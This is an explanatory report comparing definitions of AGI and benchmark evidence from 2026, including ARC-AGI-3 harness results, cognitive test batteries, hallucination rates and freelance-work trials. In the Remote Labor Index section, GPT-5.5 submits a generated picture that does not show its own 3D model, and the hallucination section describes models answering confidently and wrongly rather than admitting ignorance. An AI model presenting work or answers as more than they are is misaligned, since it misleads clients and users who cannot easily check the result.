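# How far machine learning is from human-level general flexibility, and how the risk of AGI compares with other technology risks

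## What human-level flexibility means, and what counts as a technology risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract and working out the rules of an unfamiliar game without being told them. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026).

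People disagree about how far the machine learning systems of late 2026 are from a person's ability to learn and do almost anything. They also disagree about how much worry AGI deserves compared with quantum computers, which could one day break the encryption now in wide use, and with the single-purpose AI systems that already score loans and rank news feeds. In both disputes, people often agree on what the machines can do but disagree about what the words mean.

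### How a machine learning system gets its abilities

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The system is usually built around a neural network, a large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, many billions of them in the biggest networks. In each step of training, the network produces an output, a program measures how far it is from the desired output, and an algorithm shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the examples are text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. Predicting the next word of a physics textbook or a court judgment draws on grammar, facts and patterns of argument, so a network trained on enough text learns a good deal of each. Developers call this stage pretraining. From 2019 to 2024, the dominant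 way to improve models was to use more data and computing power in pretraining, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest in the foundation's series of AI tests.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has tests. The International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that improvements increasingly come from refinement after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

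Models can also spend more computation on each answer by writing out intermediate steps, trying an approach, checking it and perhaps starting again. In ordinary use, this doesn't change the network's weights, so whatever a model works out in a session is lost afterwards unless other software stores it.

That other software is the harness, meaning the programs around a model that give it tools, memory and a way to act, such as a web browser, a folder of notes or the power to call on further models. Evaluators disagree about whether the harness should count as part of what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the whole system, because outsiders often cannot see its parts, let alone separate them. They admit that a model then becomes "more intelligent" when it is given a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The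 ARC Prize Foundation excludes task-specific harnesses from its official rankings because, in its view, scores achieved with them reflect the ingenuity of the people who built them. The boundary between model and harness also moves. Prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, and developers later built such reasoning into the models themselves.

A narrow system, built for one task or domain, may learn in much the same way as a general-purpose model, but the two differ in what they train on and what input they can take. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, better than the best scientists can, and does nothing else. A general-purpose model accepts instructions in ordinary language, so the same network can translate a letter and then debug a program. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called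 frontier models. No sharp border separates narrow systems from general ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), set out a graded scale of generality for AI agents, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that earlier work treated generality as binary.

### Skill and flexibility

Stockfish, a chess program, outplays every human but cannot play a new board game until a programmer rewrites it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains why chess skill is evidence of different things in a person and in a program. A person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability that could have been used to learn something else, so the skill is a fair sign of that ability. Developers can give a program as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, and the skill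 then largely reflects their own intelligence.

A person playing one of the ARC Prize Foundation's games sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few keys to press, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The player presses a key, sees what moves, guesses the rules and the goal, and then tries to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) distinguishes the moves used to explore from those used to carry out a plan, and only the first playthrough counts, since a second would partly measure memory. A program that pressed keys at random might eventually clear a level, but it would need far more moves than a person, and the foundation wants to measure that excess.

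Flexibility is the ability to learn new skills in unfamiliar situations from little experience. Chollet grades it by how unfamiliar the situation is. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in photographs outside its training set handles new examples of a familiar task. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would handle a broad family of related tasks, including arrangements its makers never foresaw. The highest grade requires handling entirely new tasks from anywhere in human experience, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no machine that could do so. The strictest test uses situations new to the developers as well as to the system, because a developer who knows what is coming can build in the answer.

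The distinction is hard to apply to frontier models because they have trained on so much that an outsider can rarely be sure a task is new to them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could make a known test familiar to a model. The developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The model would then have little to adapt to in the real test. But if companies can train models to be skilled in every field that anyone pays for, a lack of flexibility might matter only in unusual tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* accepts the automation of most valuable work as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. Much of the disagreement over definitions depends on whether people care about automating work or about intelligence itself.

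### Four definitions of AGI

Chollet's definition, in the foundation's current wording, is the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Because the criterion is how efficiently a system learns, a system could start with no knowledge of law or chemistry and still qualify if it learned them from about as much study as a student needs. The 2019 version explicitly defines efficiency relative to what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones.

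Google DeepMind's levels measure performance instead. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", rate a general system by the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks:

| Level | Standard on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
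| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English, and beating the average passer-by at tax law doesn't count. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and a system can qualify by demonstrating them before it is in use. They don't specify how many tasks make up "most", beyond saying that the share should be very high and probably short of 100%. The later DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues instead uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, so even one laboratory has not settled on which people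 to compare machines with.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as their standard. They follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on a century of test results, and divide cognition into ten parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each part is worth 10% of the total, and AGI means 100%, so a system that cannot store new memories can score at most 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill and say they are measuring human-level minds, not predicting economic effects. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, an early 2026 comparison of the main definitions, doubts that even a score of 100% would be enough, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to test.

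The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, so it needed a definition they could forecast a date for. Under the definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The word "every" makes this very demanding, since a system that falls short in even one occupation does not qualify.

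A system can meet some of these definitions and not others. Suppose developers train a model in every office occupation until it outperforms nearly all professionals, but it still needs hundreds of moves to learn a game that a child learns in twenty. It would meet the job-based definition but not Chollet's, and its place on DeepMind's scale would depend on how much weight the testers gave to learning new skills. Now suppose a model knows as much as a good graduate and learns as quickly. It would meet Chollet's definition and might get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. But on its first day as an actuary it would perform worse than both the top tenth of actuaries and the median actuary, so it would miss both the job-based standard and DeepMind's Competent level until it had studied. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, cost alone can determine whether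 a system is AGI. A system that costs six times as much as human labour doesn't qualify, but a fall in chip prices could make it qualify without any change in what it can do.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a real argument, that current systems are already AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing, learning efficiency and levels of capability did not, and the economic definitions could not be applied without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and scored the claim against them, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration than as an assessment of the models of late 2026.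 Its main point still holds, which is that the definitions measure different quantities and more evidence about the machines will not make them converge.

Recent assessments of whether AI has reached AGI use different definitions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs taken as a whole. Mollick judged Anthropic's newest model in November to be "almost" there. He uses "jagged" to mean that a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder. Todd, writing some months earlier about earlier models, applied the more prominent definitions and concluded that AI had not reached AGI.

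A more basic objection is that people are a poor model of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Chollet partly agrees, calling human cognition "general" only in a limited sense. But Todd gives a practical reason to keep the human benchmark: an AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person does is more like an addition to the workforce, and might act independently of it.

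### The vocabulary of risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a model that can write working attack software or a credit scorer that misjudges a whole district. Probability is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how great the harm would be, in lives, money or freedoms. Reversibility is how fully and how quickly people can undo the harm. For example, a bank can correct a wrongly refused loan, but nobody can recall leaked medical records. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, and is the extreme case of both severity and irreversibility.

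Morris and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can cause harm. People may misuse a system. A system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Or the harm may be structural, as when automation puts many people out of work without any misuse or malfunction. The danger of a given model also depends on how much its owners let it do on its own. People may come to trust a model too much when they consult it for answers, and misalignment becomes a direct concern when a model acts without supervision.

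How much priority AGI risk deserves depends partly on how far off AGI is. Morris and colleagues expect existential concerns to arise mostly at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, and think that below the Expert level the danger comes more from how people use the systems. If the Exceptional and Superhuman levels are many decades away, there is time to study the problem, and money may do more good elsewhere in the meantime. If they are a few years away, regulation and diplomacy may have little time to catch up.

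However, the distance to human-level flexibility does not settle the question of risk, partly because systems could develop dangerous abilities before general ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tying policy to three such abilities (sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research) and notes that a system could threaten national security while being unable to fold clothes or drive a car. The order in which abilities arrive also matters, and Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before it has strong ethical reasoning. If automated AI research came early, it could shorten the remaining distance.

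The nearness of AGI also does not establish that it is dangerous. A more capable system makes fewer of the mistakes that cause harm today, and one that arrives soon might be controllable. Besides the date, a planner needs to know how bad the outcome could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how long the remedy takes to prepare. If a hazard is thirty years away and its remedy takes forty years to prepare, preparation is already late. A hazard due next year may be less pressing if a software update will fix it.

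## Controlled tests: unfamiliar games and human cognitive batteries

In a controlled test, people and machines attempt the same tasks under conditions the tester sets. Chollet's definition of AGI depends on how efficiently a system learns, and the ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games without instructions, to measure this directly. The best AI systems scored under 1% when the foundation released it in March 2026. By September one had scored 99.9%, though only under the more favourable of two sets of conditions.

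### What the player sees and does

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each game uses some mix of five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. The player knows which of these controls work in the current game, but not what they do. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model gets the grid as text and is told in a short prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win.

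Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that pressing keys at random sometimes completes it, and later levels combine rules the player should have learned by then. In one maze-like game, the player has to work out how to get around, how combat works and where the patrols will go.

The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* explains that they also tested whether a single program could solve two games. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. They also required every level after the tutorial to remain unsolved after a million random actions.

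The finished set has 135 games, 25 of which anyone can play. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test frontier models through their developers' servers, and keeps the last 55 for its prize competition.

### How members of the public set the standard

The foundation brought about 500 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. In a 90-minute session, each participant played about nine games, with one attempt per game. Participants earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Nobody told them that the games were a test for AI, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered it for the final set only if at least two of them finished every level.

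The headline of ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "Humans score 100%", means that some people solved each game, not that most people can. In the ARC Prize data on the 25 public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of the 12 who tried another did.

The LessWrong commenter momom2 objects that the human standard comes only from the people who succeeded, which guarantees that humans look good. Counting only those people does raise the standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the 42% completion rate makes it plausible. A model that scores 50% may therefore be about as good as an ordinary person, and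 one that scores 100% is better than most. This bias makes the low scores of early 2026 a little less bad and the later high scores more impressive.

### How the score works

For each level that the AI completes, the scorer divides the human number of actions by the AI's number and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI also takes 10, it scores 100%. If it takes 20, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Without the squaring, the AI that took 20 actions would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous for a system that needs twice as much experience as a person. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

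The 1% case never arises in official tests of frontier models because, to limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finishes right at that limit scores 4%, and one that needs more actions scores nothing.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the game's score and the last five fifteenths. A player who matches the human baseline on the first four levels but takes twice as many actions on the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 75%. The final score is the average over all games.

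At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player's performance. On 14 April 2026, the foundation switched to the median performance of players who completed the level (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). In at least one game, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess could rule out the shortest route, so a single lucky run could set the old baseline. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% that day, so that good levels could make up for a weak one. If the player in the example clearly beats the baseline on the first four levels, the game score is now 85% instead of 75%. The two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

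ARC Prize's online documentation gave the same rule in November 2026, including the median baseline and the 115% cap. (The formula in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.) An AI that takes only about 7% fewer actions than the median player reaches the cap, so it gets the same score as one that takes half as many actions as that player.

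### Scores from March to December 2026

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) used static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. Language models made little progress on the first until late 2024, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's July model scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 took months instead of years. No frontier model reached 1% at release, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the next two models did no better. Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record of 7.8% on 24 July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then doubled Opus 5's score in the standard harness and came close to 100% in another. The December figures below come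 from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score in November.

| Model | When (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | |
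| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | |

In the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize, which built the test, found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This surprised the organization, which had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could finish.

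The foundation also found that Astra wrote itself notes as it played, in a compact code it had devised. The notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In one game, it wrote down the order in which to lengthen and shorten two coloured mechanisms. These notes suggest that Astra worked out the rules and then used them to plan. The top two entries in a 2025 preview contest had instead tried as many actions as they could, hoping to find a solution, and the winner scored 12.58%.

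### What the two harnesses measure

Most of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% seems to come from what the model retains between moves. In July, OpenAI's staff looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

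OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider's harness, called the "Provider Adapter", uses the memory features that the model's developer built for general use. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such features if they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

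Memory affected Astra's score far more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the provider's harness, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". ARC Prize's policy is to run each condition once, so the small differences among those high scores may be due to chance.

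The standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The provider's harness tests the system that customers use, and it is closer to the human test in one respect, since a person doesn't forget a train of thought after every key press. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence that the complete system can learn games of this kind at least as efficiently as a typical successful player. The 62.7% shows that the model was much less reliable when it had to manage its own notes, although Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that this weakness is shrinking too.

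Scores from different times should be compared only when they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. With the same harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Outside engineers can raise scores further. NVIDIA (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 inside its own agent system and reported a rise from 30% to 100%. However, the 30% was for the semi-private games and the 100% for the public ones, so the figures don't show how much the system added. It is also unclear which set is harder, because the technical paper describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy that ARC Prize later published describes them as harder.

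Results from software tuned to particular games are even less informative. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. In early tests, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this as a reason for keeping such harnesses out of the official rankings.

### What the runs cost

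Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize put the cost of a human participant at $12.78 per game attempted, before the bonus for solving it, which makes Astra about 27 times as expensive. The gap is smaller per solved game, because people often fail and Astra almost never did. If people solve 42% of the games they try, as they did with the public set, each solved game costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus, and Astra is about ten times as expensive. Both ratios are well above the limit of five times human cost in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, though that limit applies to jobs, not games.

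The foundation also offers a comparison with the electricity a player's brain uses, worth less than a tenth of a cent per game. This comparison is less useful because it sets the cost of energy alone against a retail price that also covers chips, staff and profit.

Much cheaper systems are already doing fairly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the foundation's competition that ran a freely available model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The entrants designed the system for this contest, so its score is stronger evidence about cost than about generality.

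### Why a full score is not AGI

OpenAI announced the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, TNW reported. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said at launch that a top score would not prove that AGI had arrived. The games are small and closed, with fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance, whereas much of what people learn to do involves chance and has no fixed rules or definite goal. ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of whether a system can come up with new ideas.

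Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which would make the tests less unfamiliar than they looked. The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's standard code for colours, which nobody had given it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes several precautions against such training, including private games that differ from the public ones. However, outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, and the foundation's report on Astra doesn't discuss possible training on similar games.

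Even with these doubts, the result undercuts a common claim about the limits of machine learning. In April 2026, the technical paper argued that AI reasoning was tied to a model's existing knowledge and task-specific training, and that even the latest models had limited ability to handle new domains. The games use no language and almost no outside knowledge, yet within months a model was learning them faster than most people. Unless training on similar games explains this result, frontier systems can now work out unfamiliar rules from little experience, at least when the rules are fixed and the whole task takes a person a few minutes. The games don't test learning that takes weeks or tasks where it isn't clear what counts as success.

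### A battery based on human intelligence tests

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of learning in depth. Hendrycks and colleagues instead test all ten abilities in their definition of AGI, with simple tasks adapted from the tests that psychologists give to people. To test planning, for example, an examiner asks the model to arrange a 14-day trip through three cities with limited flights. For long-term memory, the examiner tells it something one day and asks about it the next. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores for two OpenAI models:

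| Ability (maximum 10 each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, reading and writing, but could not retain anything from one day to the next. It also got none of the four memory retrieval points for avoiding made-up facts. Most of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing.

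The total depends heavily on weighting all ten abilities equally. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 28 of the 70 points elsewhere. If those three abilities together counted for 60% of the total instead of 30%, its total would rise from 57% to 74% (0.6 × 29/30 + 0.4 × 28/70).

The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together as fractions and takes the tenth root, penalises the weakest ability and gives a very different answer. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, which hides all the progress between them. If GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for storing memories, its geometric mean would have been 49%, while its ordinary total would have risen only from 57% to 58%.

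Which rule is better depends on whether one ability can make up for another. Someone who couldn't form new memories would struggle in almost any job, however good they were at calculus, which supports a heavy penalty for such a gap. But that person could keep a diary, and a model can use a harness that stores notes. Hendrycks and colleagues test the underlying abilities one by one so that workarounds don't mask a weakness. Their battery is therefore better at finding missing abilities than at predicting what a complete system can do. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a system's performance can differ from its underlying abilities.

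The scoring also gives little weight to flexibility. The task most like ARC-AGI-3 is a card-sorting test in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It is worth one point in a hundred, and GPT-5 failed it.

In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026. The zero for discovering unstated rules is probably out of date, given Astra's success with far more complicated ones. Newer models' memory scores are harder to predict because they depend on how much help the examiner allows from a harness.

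### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a different list of ten abilities: perception, generation (of text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking. Executive functions include planning and holding back a habitual response.

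Under their procedure, evaluators first test AI systems on many tasks for each ability, using questions the developers have not seen. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. Finally, they work out where the AI falls in the range of human results for each ability. The resulting profile might show that a system is better than nearly everyone at reasoning but worse than most at learning. This avoids the problem of weighting but doesn't produce a single figure to track.

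Many of the tests the framework called for did not exist yet. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of the five abilities where it thought good ones were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning, which is central to Chollet's definition, was therefore among the abilities researchers were least able to measure.

### Whether models know what they don't know

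One easily tested part of metacognition is whether a model declines to answer questions it would get wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

In autumn 2026, the leading models differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, Artificial Analysis put the share answered wrongly at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). If each model got 60 out of 100 questions right, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and admit ignorance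 on about 16, while Gemini 4 Argon would answer one or two wrongly and admit ignorance on the rest.

The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest makes six false statements. One that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 15% of the rest makes nine, despite its lower rate. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% but be useless, so the rate needs to be read alongside how much the model knows.

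The hallucination rate also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra, the September model, had a rate of 51% on Artificial Analysis's benchmark, down from its predecessor's 92%, according to TNW. In its launch post, OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for the same model on an internal test, but two Stanford researchers found almost no description of how the company had run that test.

These results don't match those from the games. In the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points at learning unfamiliar rules, but it was far more likely to give confident wrong answers about facts. People who rely on a model's answers may care more about the second difference, because they can't tell such an answer from a right one without checking it.

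## Trials on paid work and physical tasks

Paid work can lack the fixed rules and clear wins of an ARC-AGI-3 game. A client who orders an advertisement, for example, may have only a rough idea of how it should look, and can refuse the result. Several groups have tested AI on paid work, and their results look contradictory. In July 2026, the best model produced acceptable work on about one freelance project in six. In a different trial, by February of that year, experts had rated an older model's work at least as good as a professional's about three times in four.

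### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on a project and charged about $600. Judges must be able to assess the results by looking or listening, so most projects involve work such as animation, 3D models, product design or music.

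An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, works alone and hands in finished files. Human evaluators compare these with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last column converts them into whole projects.

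| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best models available in December would probably score higher.

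Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it found no more faults or the budget ran out. Such upgrades can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after an earlier round of them. Fable 5 also had a larger budget than the other two models tested in July, $150 per project instead of $50, because its output is more expensive per word.

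At those prices, Fable 5 was not clearly cheaper than a freelancer. If every run had used its whole budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with the $600 the average client paid. The actual figure is lower because many runs finished under budget, but neither figure includes the time a client would spend separating the 38 acceptable results from the 202 unacceptable ones.

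### A ring and a bathroom

In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of the original's rectangular, emerald-cut one. The AI had a photograph of the original ring and a table of specifications. It had to deliver a 3D model of the new version and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring was much better than any earlier model's and might pass at a glance, but a professional jewellery designer would not hand it in. When the evaluators looked closely, they found that the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude rounded shapes.

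GPT-5.5 failed in a more worrying way on an architecture project. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Designers normally build a 3D model of the room and use software to produce the pictures from it, so that the pictures match the measurements. GPT-5.5's 3D model was a misshapen set of blocks without surface detail, and the attractive picture it submitted came from an image generator and did not show that model. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it and found out later that the builder had nothing to work from.

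The Center for AI Safety thinks a client would also have rejected Fable 5's versions of the ring, the bathroom and an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The newer failures are closer to professional work than the older ones, but they take more expertise to spot.

### Why the automated judge was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace it. The judge opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its pass mark until it agreed with people about four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two models it had not seen before:

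| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Judging a 3D project properly requires opening it in the right program, turning the object around and looking for faults. Current agents are weak at this kind of computer use, so the judge had the same blind spots as the worker. It could catch the fake bathroom only by inspecting the geometry. The pass mark may have made the judging less reliable still, since the researchers had set it using older models, whose failures were probably easier to see.

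The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An AI judge can therefore help track which models are improving, but people need to check its estimate of how much work the models can do.

### GDPval, where models match professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* gives a much more favourable picture. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation from a client's request and a price spreadsheet.

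Other experts from the same occupation then compared the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took them more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles, and Grok's work occasionally included its name. When the study was released in 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was rated better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

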